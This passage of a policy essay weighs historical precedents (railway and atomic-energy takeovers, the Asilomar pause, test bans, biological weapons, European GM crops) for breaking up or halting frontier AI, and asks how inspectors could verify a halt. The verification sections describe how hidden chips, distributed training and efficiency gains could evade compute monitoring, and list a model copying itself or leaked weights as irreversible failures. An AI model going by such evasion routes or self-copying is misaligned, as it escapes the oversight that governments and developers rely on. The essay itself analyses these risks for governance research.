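The same thing has happened to the case against Google. The Justice Department sued in 2020, and in 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, in part by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He thought the government had overreached, because Google had not used Chrome to carry out the illegal restraints. He also let Google keep paying for placement, since a ban might have severely harmed some of the companies that receive the money. Instead, he required Google to share some of its search data with competitors and barred it from signing exclusive contracts.

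Both sides have appealed. Bloomberg's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported that the Justice Department and a group of states filed their notices on 3 February 2026. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole ruling. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reports that Google also wants to keep its search data from AI companies such as OpenAI, which Google describes as "already succeeding as wildly as any technology in human history". By late May, Google had not had to hand over any data, because a technical committee was still working out who would qualify and on what terms.

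The government has narrowed its demands to a ban on the payments, the sole subject of the cross-appeal in the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on 21 October. MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026) quotes the government's claim that Mehta made "one legal error", which was to reject the ban without first deciding whether competition required one. The main request to reconsider selling Chrome comes from a non-party, the American Economic Liberties Project, in its *Amicus Brief*. Perlman's *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (2026) reports that the appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027, alongside the FTC's appeal in its case against Meta. A forced sale of Chrome therefore looks unlikely, though a tougher remedy is still possible.

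Judge Brinkema took the same approach when she refused to break up Google's advertising business. Legal 500 reports that she expected private lawsuits against Google to give it another reason to obey her orders.

These decisions make it harder to restructure the AI industry through the courts. Mehta wanted a close connection between the asset the government asked Google to sell and the conduct that broke the law. To make Google sell DeepMind on that reasoning, the government would have to show that Google had used DeepMind to monopolise a market, and evidence that DeepMind's models were dangerous would be irrelevant.

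### The railways, 1917–1920

In the winter of 1917, months after the United States entered the First World War, loaded freight wagons were standing idle outside the eastern ports because the ships, the terminals and the competing railway companies could not keep up. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways in the last days of December, under a power that Congress had given him the year before. (Harry Truman had no such law behind him when he seized the steel mills in 1952, and lost in court.)

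The government left the shares with their owners and promised them a yearly payment based on the companies' earnings over the previous three years. Most managers and workers kept their jobs. William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary, ran the railways as one system. He sent freight by the shortest route regardless of who owned the track, pooled wagons and terminals, and cut duplicate passenger trains.

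Rail traffic moved more freely in 1918, but it is hard to know how much private managers would have improved it if competition law had let them cooperate. Freight rates did not rise enough to cover large wage increases, so the takeover cost taxpayers more than $1 billion. The railway unions campaigned to keep the system under public control, but Congress returned it to its owners on 1 March 1920 and gave the federal railway regulator stronger powers.

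For people who want public control of AI, this case is encouraging in some ways. It shows that an American government can take over a whole industry almost overnight, pay the owners, and give it back 26 months later. It is also evidence against the fear that emergency powers never end, but only partial evidence, because the regulator kept its new powers. The takeover was a form of public control without full ownership, much like the orders the Pentagon threatened to give Anthropic.

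The comparison is weaker on the points that matter most for safety. Officials already knew what a well-run railway looked like and could see whether freight was arriving, but nobody yet knows what a safe superintelligence project looks like. AI researchers who dislike the new management can also leave the country, whereas the track stayed in place. McAdoo also wanted to get more out of the industry, and he removed competition between the companies because it was slowing them down.

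### Atomic energy, 1946–1954

Atomic energy is the takeover most like the national AI project that Aschenbrenner predicted. The government had built the bomb itself, so in 1946 Congress had no private industry to seize and instead prevented one from forming. The Atomic Energy Act made the government the only lawful owner of the material for bombs and reactors and of the plants that produced it. It also made most information about them secret from the moment anyone discovered it. A commission of five civilians took charge, and a special committee of Congress oversaw it. Private companies still ran many of the plants as contractors.

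The monopoly kept out American companies but not other countries. The Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the wartime project, tested a bomb in 1949. Britain had contributed scientists to that project, but the Act cut it off from the results, so it built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. An American AI project that shut out its allies could likewise push them to build their own systems.

State control also didn't lead to restraint. It ended competition between companies, but states still competed with each other. The American stockpile grew from about a dozen nuclear weapons in 1947 to well over a thousand by 1954, and in the same period the government developed the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. In 1949 most of the commission's civilian members advised against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman overruled them.

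In 1954 Congress let private companies own and run reactors under licence, because it wanted nuclear electricity and feared that other countries would get it first. The government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years.

In *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill, James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, treats all this as a warning. He argues that the commission put weapons ahead of electricity, and that it discredited nuclear energy with the public by testing bombs within sight of Las Vegas and lying about it. In the 1970s Congress abolished the commission and gave the job of regulating reactors to a separate agency.

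His point about priorities is fair and applies to any AI project the Pentagon helps run, since military uses would probably come before medicine. The lies are an even better warning, because the agency that ran the tests also told the public they were safe. A national AI project would need a separate body to judge its safety from the first day; American nuclear power didn't get one for almost thirty years.

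Other parts of the piece are much weaker. Erwin suggests that nuclear electricity could eventually have cost consumers almost nothing, but he offers no evidence. He also blames the Defense Department for delaying the internet by up to 17 years by restricting access to Arpanet, the network that came before it. But the department paid for Arpanet, and a company might not have built such a network sooner.

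### When more innovation is the problem

Almost all of these governments wanted an industry to produce more or serve customers better, whether that meant more oil companies, cheaper telephone calls, better software or faster trains. Even the Allies' break-up of IG Farben, which was meant to weaken the company, left Germany with a more inventive chemical industry. So when economists call a break-up a success, they are usually describing a result that people who want to slow frontier AI are trying to prevent.

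Suppose that breaking up the AI companies sped up frontier development by as much as the Bell division increased telephone patenting. A lab that produced a new generation of models every 180 days would then produce one about every 151 days. A compulsory wait of 29 days after each model would only bring the industry back to its old pace, and Anthropic's voluntary 14 days would make up less than half of the difference. (Patents aren't generations of models, so this shows the direction of the problem better than its size.)

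None of this is a problem for people whose main complaint is monopoly. If they think AI is useful and its owners are too powerful, the Bell and IG Farben studies are some of the best evidence they have. Another result offers some comfort to people who want AI to be both less concentrated and safer. After Bell was divided, inventors worked in about 7% more technical subfields than the comparison predicted, and relied less on Bell's own patents. More labs might likewise try more approaches to safety, and one might find something that a few big labs had missed, but they would also try more ways of making models powerful.

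The Bell break-up did slow Bell's own successors, which filed 24% fewer patents. Total patenting rose only because other companies more than made up for the decline, and about 63% of the increase came from companies that had already been patenting before 1981. AI also has many existing companies that could fill such a gap. A government could prevent this by limiting how much computing power anyone may use to train a model, but that limit would slow AI down even without a break-up.

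## What earlier moratoria and bans achieved

Governments impose moratoria and bans to get less out of an industry, whereas they usually break up companies to get more. Many people doubt that a ban can hold back a useful technology for long. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman wrote in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* that with technologies like AI "proliferation is the default", a claim that Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* tries to rebut. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thought AI was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor. Eight months later he was asking the whole industry to slow down, though he still considers a pause infeasible.

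### Technologies that nobody built

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues that technological restraint is more common than it looks. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it never got past the design stage. Maas lists about 160 possible cases of restraint, many of which still need proper investigation.

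The hydrogen bomb is famous, but few people have heard of the larger bomb that Edward Teller proposed, which was never built. People who judge from memory will therefore underestimate how common restraint is. Counting every unbuilt technology as a case of restraint would overestimate it, because some would never have worked or made money.

Suppose inventors seriously proposed 20 dangerous technologies. Companies and governments built ten and dropped ten, but four of the dropped ones were not worth building anyway. People therefore held back on six of the 16 technologies worth building, or 38%. Looking only at the technologies that exist would suggest no restraint at all, while counting all ten dropped ones would suggest that people held back half the time.

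Maas's list probably includes some poor examples. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also heavy and weak. He acknowledges that motives are hard to establish, and warns that people tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

Jeffrey Heninger uses a stricter test in the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. The project includes only cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. He has studied three: nuclear power, geoengineering (cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere) and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

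Even these are not clear-cut. His colleague Rick Korzekwa has doubts about them in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, mainly because nobody knows who would have collected the gains. Infecting volunteers might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975

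In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg's team at Stanford combined DNA from a monkey tumour virus with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Other biologists wondered what would happen if such DNA got into gut bacteria and escaped. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where about eighty people argued over the hazards until midnight.

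In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* that asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into self-copying rings of DNA, and the other joined DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to self-copying DNA. The letter had no legal force and no inspectors enforced it, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

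The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with precautions that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments. They kept a few experiments off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists will sometimes agree to prohibitions on their own work. American guidelines followed in July 1976. Scientists who broke them risked losing federal grants, while companies followed them voluntarily. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, delayed some of the work until a citizens' review board had examined it. Officials relaxed the guidelines over the next few years.

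*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites this history as proof that careful controls need not stop research. It quotes Berg, who wrote in 2008 that scientists had since done countless experiments "without reported incident". The lack of reported incidents could mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was always small. The second explanation is probably right, because nothing terrible happened after officials loosened the rules.

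The pause had drawbacks, and some scientists resented it. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned at an earlier meeting that scientists would lose grants and time to precautions, and that people trying to control cancer should accept some risk. But almost nobody had money at stake yet, since Genentech, the first big company to use the technique, was not founded until 1976.

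### Nuclear tests, 1958–1963

An American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific in 1954 was more than twice as powerful as its designers expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. After years of protest, the three countries that then had nuclear weapons, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, had stopped testing by early November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. They had no signed agreement to stop, and France, which was not part of the arrangement, tested its first bomb in 1960.

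The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. In October the Soviets exploded the most powerful bomb in history. A series of tests that large takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists probably began preparing during the moratorium. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out about 180 tests, more than in any other year.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites an estimate attributed to President Kennedy that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war, and argues that governments accept more intrusive agreements when they fear the danger this much. In August 1963, less than a year after the crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground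 tests because they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, and without inspections it was hard to distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain kept to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and fallout dropped sharply. But the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. France and China refused to sign and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger suggests that test bans probably kept bombs from growing more powerful, since the largest bomb ever tested dates from 1961. That may be right, but more accurate missiles had also made such enormous bombs pointless.

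It may have helped that both superpowers already had hydrogen bombs. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports one researcher's conclusion that rivals will not regard an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

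### Biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons. Nearly every country has joined, but the convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

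The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it, and then expanded its own biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, many at institutes that were officially civilian. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

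Heninger counts the treaties and taboos against biological weapons among the strongest for any technology, because no country now openly has a programme, but he acknowledges that the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention stopped only the countries that intended to comply. The United States also gave up little when Nixon renounced biological weapons, because it had a large nuclear arsenal and little need for them. That arsenal also kept the Soviet programme from giving Moscow a decisive advantage. If AI could give a country such an advantage, secretly violating a ban on it would be far more dangerous.

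### New American nuclear plants

For decades hardly anyone started building a nuclear power plant in the United States, although no federal law has ever banned new ones. Construction of every American reactor in service began in 1978 or earlier, except for two at the Vogtle site in Georgia. In 1973 the government forecast that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but it has supplied about 20% since the late 1980s.

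In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger attributes the rising cost and construction time of US nuclear reactors to safety regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger isn't sure whether activists planned the increases or the regulator had no reason to care whether anyone built a plant.

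He also estimates what the country gave up, which depends heavily on the fuel that nuclear power would replace. Suppose nuclear plants under a better regulator replaced coal for 20% of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, and each megawatt-hour cost $20 less. The country would save $16 billion a year, and cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year. If the plants replaced natural gas instead, they would save about 2,000 lives a year and almost no money.

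Others think the nuclear industry would have struggled anyway. AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, blames technological complexity as well as government policy, and describes nuclear power as "long on promises and short on performance". Pendleton, Levite and Dalton, in *New Nuclear Responsibility*, list delays and cost overruns alongside worries about safety and waste. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis. But France gets 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants, and South Korea builds them for about a quarter of the American cost, so the technology itself can't be the whole explanation. Restraint and poor economics probably both contributed to the industry's struggles.

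The last of these plants broke ground before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the accident can't have started the halt. Building resumed at Vogtle in 2013, with federal loan guarantees, and the two reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024. AI is now helping to revive the industry. Pendleton and his co-authors attribute much of the new interest to technology companies looking for electricity, and Guerra and Khlaaf complain that the Trump administration used a supposed AI arms race to justify its 2025 order to reform the nuclear regulator.

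### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crop from October 1998 to May 2004, although it never passed a moratorium. (Harrison dates the pause to 1999–2002.) In June 1999 five governments, including France's and Italy's, announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing the crops, and they had enough votes to do so.

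The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals of genetically modified crops. By then the EU had written its rules and resumed approvals, starting with a sweet maize that companies could import but not grow in the EU.

The effect on farming has lasted much longer than the pause. Harrison puts the area under genetically modified crops at about 0.1 million hectares in Europe and more than 70 million in the United States. But European farmers still feed their animals imported modified soya, and the companies that developed the crops kept selling to farmers in the Americas.

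Harrison thinks this may be the best precedent for AI, because the companies expected large profits and no accident had harmed anyone. He estimates that protests raised the chance of the pause by 30 to 50 percentage points. The estimate is one person's judgement, and he discloses that he has taken part in AI protests.

### Gain-of-function research, 2014–2017

Some virologists make viruses more contagious or more harmful, hoping to learn which natural mutations to watch for. This is the most controversial kind of "gain-of-function" research. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and flu researchers then voluntarily paused such work for about a year.

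In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make the flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked scientists who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. It acted after accidents at government laboratories that summer. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storage room. The pause affected about 20 projects, roughly half of which later got exemptions, and it did not cover research with private or foreign funding.

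The pause ended in December 2017, when officials set up a panel to review risky projects before funding them. The panel reviewed only a handful in the following years. Officials struggled throughout to decide what counted as dangerous. In 2016, the National Institutes of Health judged that the pause did not apply to a project on bat coronaviruses, carried out partly in Wuhan, and let it continue. People still argue about that decision. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another suspension of funding until a new policy was ready.

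### Which cases does frontier AI resemble?

| Case | Number of actors | Can outsiders see violations? | Commercial value | Substitutes | Did a disaster come first? | How the restraint ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Perhaps hundreds of laboratories | Rarely, unless scientists publish | Small at the time | Other experiments | No | Safety rules replaced it |
| Nuclear tests | Three countries | Yes in the air, less reliably underground | Almost none | Underground tests after 1963 | Yes, the 1954 fallout | Moscow broke the moratorium; the treaty still holds |
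| Biological weapons | Nearly every country | Rarely | None for the weapons, large for the biology | Nuclear weapons, for a few countries | Japanese attacks on China, decades before | It continues, but the Soviets cheated for 17 years |
| American nuclear plants | Dozens of power companies | Yes | Large but disputed | Coal and gas | No | Two subsidised reactors |
| Modified crops in Europe | 15 governments and a few seed companies | Usually, by testing crops | Moderate | Ordinary crops | No | New rules, but little planting |
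| Gain-of-function research | About 20 projects | Through grant records | Little | Safer experiments | Laboratory accidents, no outbreak | Case-by-case review |
| Frontier AI | A few labs in two countries | Buildings yes, training hardly | Very large | Existing models | The Hugging Face attack | No halt yet |

Of these precedents, nuclear testing is closest to frontier AI in the number of actors. A handful of American labs and a few Chinese ones train the most capable models, and, as Heninger points out, they have few suppliers. But the labs, like the power and seed companies, are private companies that need to grow.

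A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a nuclear plant, but the work done inside it is easier to hide. Korzekwa notes that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine, just as a Soviet weapons institute could look like a civilian one. Governments would need some way to detect hidden training, a problem they did not face when banning new power plants.

None of the earlier cases comes close to AI in commercial value. The nearest is American nuclear power, where Heninger's figure of $16 billion a year in savings is about 2% of what four technology companies plan to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. This is only a rough guide to scale, because a yearly saving isn't the same thing as an investment. Korzekwa could reasonably call the sums in Heninger's cases large when yearly funding for AI was around $100 billion, but the four companies now plan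 to spend more than seven times that in 2026.

Customers could keep using today's models, much as farmers in the European case kept planting ordinary seed. For the labs, a limit on computing power would look more like the 1963 treaty, after which the nuclear powers moved their tests underground. Finke expects that labs would keep improving AI under such a limit through better data and algorithms.

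The Hugging Face attack most resembles the laboratory accidents of 2014, which alarmed specialists, hurt hardly anyone and led to a narrow pause within months. An accident doesn't necessarily have to kill more people to provoke a bigger reaction. Germany decided to close its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011, to which Japan's government attributes one death from radiation. Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima years later.

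The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause work on advanced AI until a new department had written rules, much as happened with recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research. Both of those pauses were tied to a specific task and ended within about three years. Anyone who thinks AI safety will take decades should worry that a similar pause would end too soon. The American nuclear halt, which nobody announced, lasted by far the longest of the halts that have ended.

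Finke found that none of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed, including the Biological Weapons Convention, sets conditions for ending the restraint once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover countries that want to leave early. For AI, he suggests a fixed-term moratorium, at the start of which governments would create an organisation to specify what would make further development safe. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to react if an outsider started building one.

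A weakness of a fixed period is that labs expecting it to end could spend the time preparing to race, as Soviet weapons scientists apparently did before September 1961. Finke acknowledges this and says the agreement might need tighter limits to prevent it, which would be harder to enforce.

### Is AI too valuable to stop?

The usual objection to these precedents is that none of the technologies promised economic or military gains anything like those of AI. Amodei wrote in January that there are "literally trillions of dollars per year" to be made, and that he could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to give them up. A commenter on an online copy of Heninger's essay, *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, argues that AI pays off faster than nuclear power because a company can train and sell a model within a year, and that politicians will therefore find it harder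 to win support for strict rules.

Maas largely concedes the point. He thinks restraint was easier in the past when a project was long and uncertain with nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI labs sell a product at every stage, and no single institution controls them. Public dislike was weak when he wrote in 2022, but the midterm campaigns against data centres suggest it has grown since.

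Heninger replies that politicians don't know AI will deliver these gains; they have only been told it will, just as they were once told that nuclear power would supply most of the country's electricity. This argument was stronger in 2023, before Anthropic was earning $17 billion a quarter, but it still applies to superintelligence, whose benefits remain a forecast.

Geoengineering shows that people can forgo enormous gains. Heninger's study for AI Impacts estimates its benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, for a direct cost of $1–10 billion a year. Yet opposition has stopped most of the research. According to Harrison, Harvard scientists postponed a balloon flight in northern Sweden about a month after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people. The flight would not have released any particles. But AI labs can charge for their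 models, while no company could charge the world for cooler weather, and this difference matters more than the size of the total benefit.

The military half of the objection is harder to answer. The clearest counterexample is probably Sweden, which had the ability to build nuclear weapons by the late 1950s but formally gave up the programme in 1968. Harrison attributes this to cost, shifting public opinion and doubts that a small arsenal would deter anyone. But Sweden was not competing for first place, unlike the United States and the Soviet Union, which gave up only the tests that spread fallout and used underground tests to keep improving their bombs. Harrison concedes that AI is more strategically important than his examples.

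Heninger also argues that a technology that eventually spreads may still spread slowly, and asks whether the long run means a year, a decade or 300 years. If a few years of safety research would be enough, an imperfect pause could still be worthwhile. He thinks history offers decent evidence for pauses of about 50 years and little for anything much longer.

Heninger argues that a lasting halt would not need the world government or police state that some critics fear, since the American nuclear halt needed only an ordinary regulator. Heninger also argues that when rules crush an industry's main centre of innovation, the work typically doesn't simply move abroad. But AI already has a second centre in China, whose models Finke puts about seven months behind America's, so work could continue there without having to move.

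Korzekwa worries that a halt as successful as the nuclear one might not be enough. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a country that builds a fifth of the plants it planned avoids most of the danger. But if a single AI system could endanger everyone, a ban might prevent nothing even if nine of ten labs obeyed it.

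## Whether a halt in one country would hold

Chinese labs would probably keep working through an American ban, which would not apply to them, so critics of a halt expect it to give China the lead. Amodei shares this fear, although he wants AI to slow down. In September he warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" and called for continued limits on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised a more immediate concern in November, saying that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already used in cyberattacks, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported.

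People who mainly fear Chinese power have a good reason to reject a halt that binds only Americans. Those who think nobody can control superintelligence have less reason to care which country builds it first, but they should still worry that an American halt would only cause the accident to happen in another country.

### How far behind is China?

The best-known estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that combines the results of many tests into a single capability score. For each score, Epoch counts the months between the first American model and the first Chinese model to reach it. In January 2026 it put the average lag since 2023 at seven months, the figure Finke also uses, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In October 2025 it estimated that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months.

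The two figures look inconsistent because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. One likely reason for the difference is that the three-month average includes a period when Meta, an American company, published some of the best open models. The Chinese lag is a rough guide to how soon a rival country's labs could catch up, and the open-weight lag to how soon anyone with enough chips could run an equally good model, whatever Congress did.

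Both estimates are old by this industry's standards, and both could be wrong in either direction. Epoch can only test models it has access to, so a lab that keeps its best model private looks weaker than it is. A lab that trains its models to do well on tests looks stronger than it is. Barnett and Scher include how to measure the American lead in their list of about 400 open research questions.

The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times describes Chinese models as often cheaper and "by some measures" just as capable. Bessent says China is "probably many years behind" in chips. Both could be true, since a company can train a good model on imported, rented or smuggled chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, believes that America is ahead but that China is close enough to think it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

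If American labs had a seven-month lead and stopped for two years while Chinese labs kept up their present pace, the Chinese labs would draw level after seven months and end the halt 17 months ahead. But they might not keep up that pace. In September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training a model on a better one's answers. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use the method. If Chinese labs do rely on American models, they would have less to copy during a halt. At half their present pace, they would take 14 months to catch up and would end the halt ahead by only five months' work at the present pace.

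That is still a lead, so distillation weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Once Chinese labs had passed the American models, they would also have to run for themselves the expensive experiments that American labs run now.

### Could the labs move abroad?

A lab that could not train in California might try Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. Its engineers could leave within weeks, but they would need a data centre. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that most AI chips are in American data centres, although the number in smaller countries is growing fast. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took four months, and a lab would first need the chips and electricity.

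The American government also has some power over both. On 20 November President Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the country, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Four days earlier his administration had announced that shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would require a licence. It wanted to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres, but Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States. An American lab could therefore still ship chips to Malaysia under this rule, and a halt that applied only on American soil would leave the lab free to train there. To prevent this, Congress would have to regulate what American companies do abroad as well.

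### What inspectors can see

Frontier training is easy to notice because it is so big. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips. With cooling, each chip draws very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. A company can hardly hide the power lines, the cooling equipment or the bill. Satellites can photograph the site, and officials can look for gaps in the records of who bought the chips.

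AI chips are traceable because few factories make them. Those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for lithography machines and for high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip fast enough to keep it busy. An inspector at each factory could count almost every new AI chip in the world. Finding chips that companies have already sold is much harder, and smuggled chips are the hardest to find because they leave few records.

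Running a model takes far less equipment than training it. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and the weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A halt is therefore much more likely to hold if it prevents a dangerous model from being trained. If a lab trains one and promises to delete it, rival governments can't be sure that every copy is gone, because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines.

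Training may also become harder to detect. In distributed training, a developer divides the work between several smaller sites that exchange results over the internet, and each site might be small enough to escape monitoring. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet companies to look for the traffic between sites, although a skilled opponent might disguise it.

### The Closing Window

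Barnett asks whether governments that wanted to restrain AI in a few years' time would still be able to. He assumes that they would use a system like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. He then describes 15 ways in which such a system could become harder or impossible to set up, and rates how hard each would be to undo:

| What goes wrong | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
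|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | Someone learns to fool the monitoring | Existing chips, or new chip factories, spread too widely to track | |
| Limits on training | | Distributed training improves; restrictions on research fail | Algorithms become more efficient; a new method needs far less compute |
| Dangerous models | | | A lab trains one; its weights get out; a model starts copying itself |
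| Politics | AI companies lobby successfully; countries refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations | Society comes to depend on AI; war breaks out or power spreads to more countries | |

The problems also make one another worse. If thousands of chips are missing, for example, every improvement in efficiency makes those chips more dangerous. Governments might themselves cause the shortage of information by stockpiling chips before an expected halt, or by refusing to let inspectors into military data centres.

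Like Barnett's earlier ratings with Scher, these are the judgements of someone who favours a halt. He gives no probabilities and no date by which the window will close, because he thinks nobody can know where the points of no return are. He concludes that governments should act early. That is reasonable for measures that impose little burden, but the same argument could justify almost any burden, so it matters that most of his proposals are modest. He would have governments track chips, build location trackers into new ones, steer small customers towards renting chips instead of buying them, and require labs to report what their models can do, none of which would stop a lab from training its next model.

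A more doubtful assumption is that existing models are safe enough to keep running during a halt. Barnett counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could do enormous harm itself or substantially help to build one that could. Labs already use their models to develop better ones, and he does not specify how much help counts as substantial. If today's models meet his definition, a halt would also have to control the chips that run them, which he says may be prohibitively difficult.

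### When the same result needs fewer chips

Barnett cites estimates that the number of operations needed to train an equally good model falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model that governments want to prevent takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, it would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ (10²⁶ ÷ 3⁴) after four years of threefold annual improvement, or about 8 × 10²² if the improvement were sixfold.

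| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Operations needed after four years | Chips needed to finish in four months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 10,000 |
| Threefold | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 120 |
| Sixfold | 8 × 10²² | 8 |

(The last column assumes today's chips, each running at a full 10¹⁵ operations a second. Real training wastes more than half of that, so the true numbers would be higher, while future chips will be faster.)

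Ten thousand chips fill a data centre, while 120 use about as much electricity as a supermarket and eight fit in a single server. The limit of 10²⁵ operations in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would no longer cover this model after about two years at threefold annual improvement, or 15 months at sixfold. Officials would have to keep lowering the limit, which would cover more universities and ordinary businesses each time.

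But these rates apply when thousands of well-paid people are looking for improvements and have huge clusters to test them on. A halt that also covered research would take away much of both. If efficiency then improved by only 50 percent a year, the same model would still need about 2 × 10²⁵ operations after four years, which would still be over the bill's limit. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need at least some restrictions on research. He suggests regular interviews with researchers, which may be practical because few people can advance the frontier. Interviews would be much less practical once AI systems could do the research themselves.

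Estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient vary widely. If efficiency rose 60-fold a year for four years, a single chip could train the model in about two hours, which is hard to believe. The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different abilities and disagree over whether to count better training data as efficiency. Some techniques also help large models much more than small ones, so someone with eight hidden chips might gain far less than the average. A developer can imitate an existing model with relatively little computing power, but there would be nothing to imitate if a halt came before anyone had trained the dangerous model.

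### America alone, with allies, or with China

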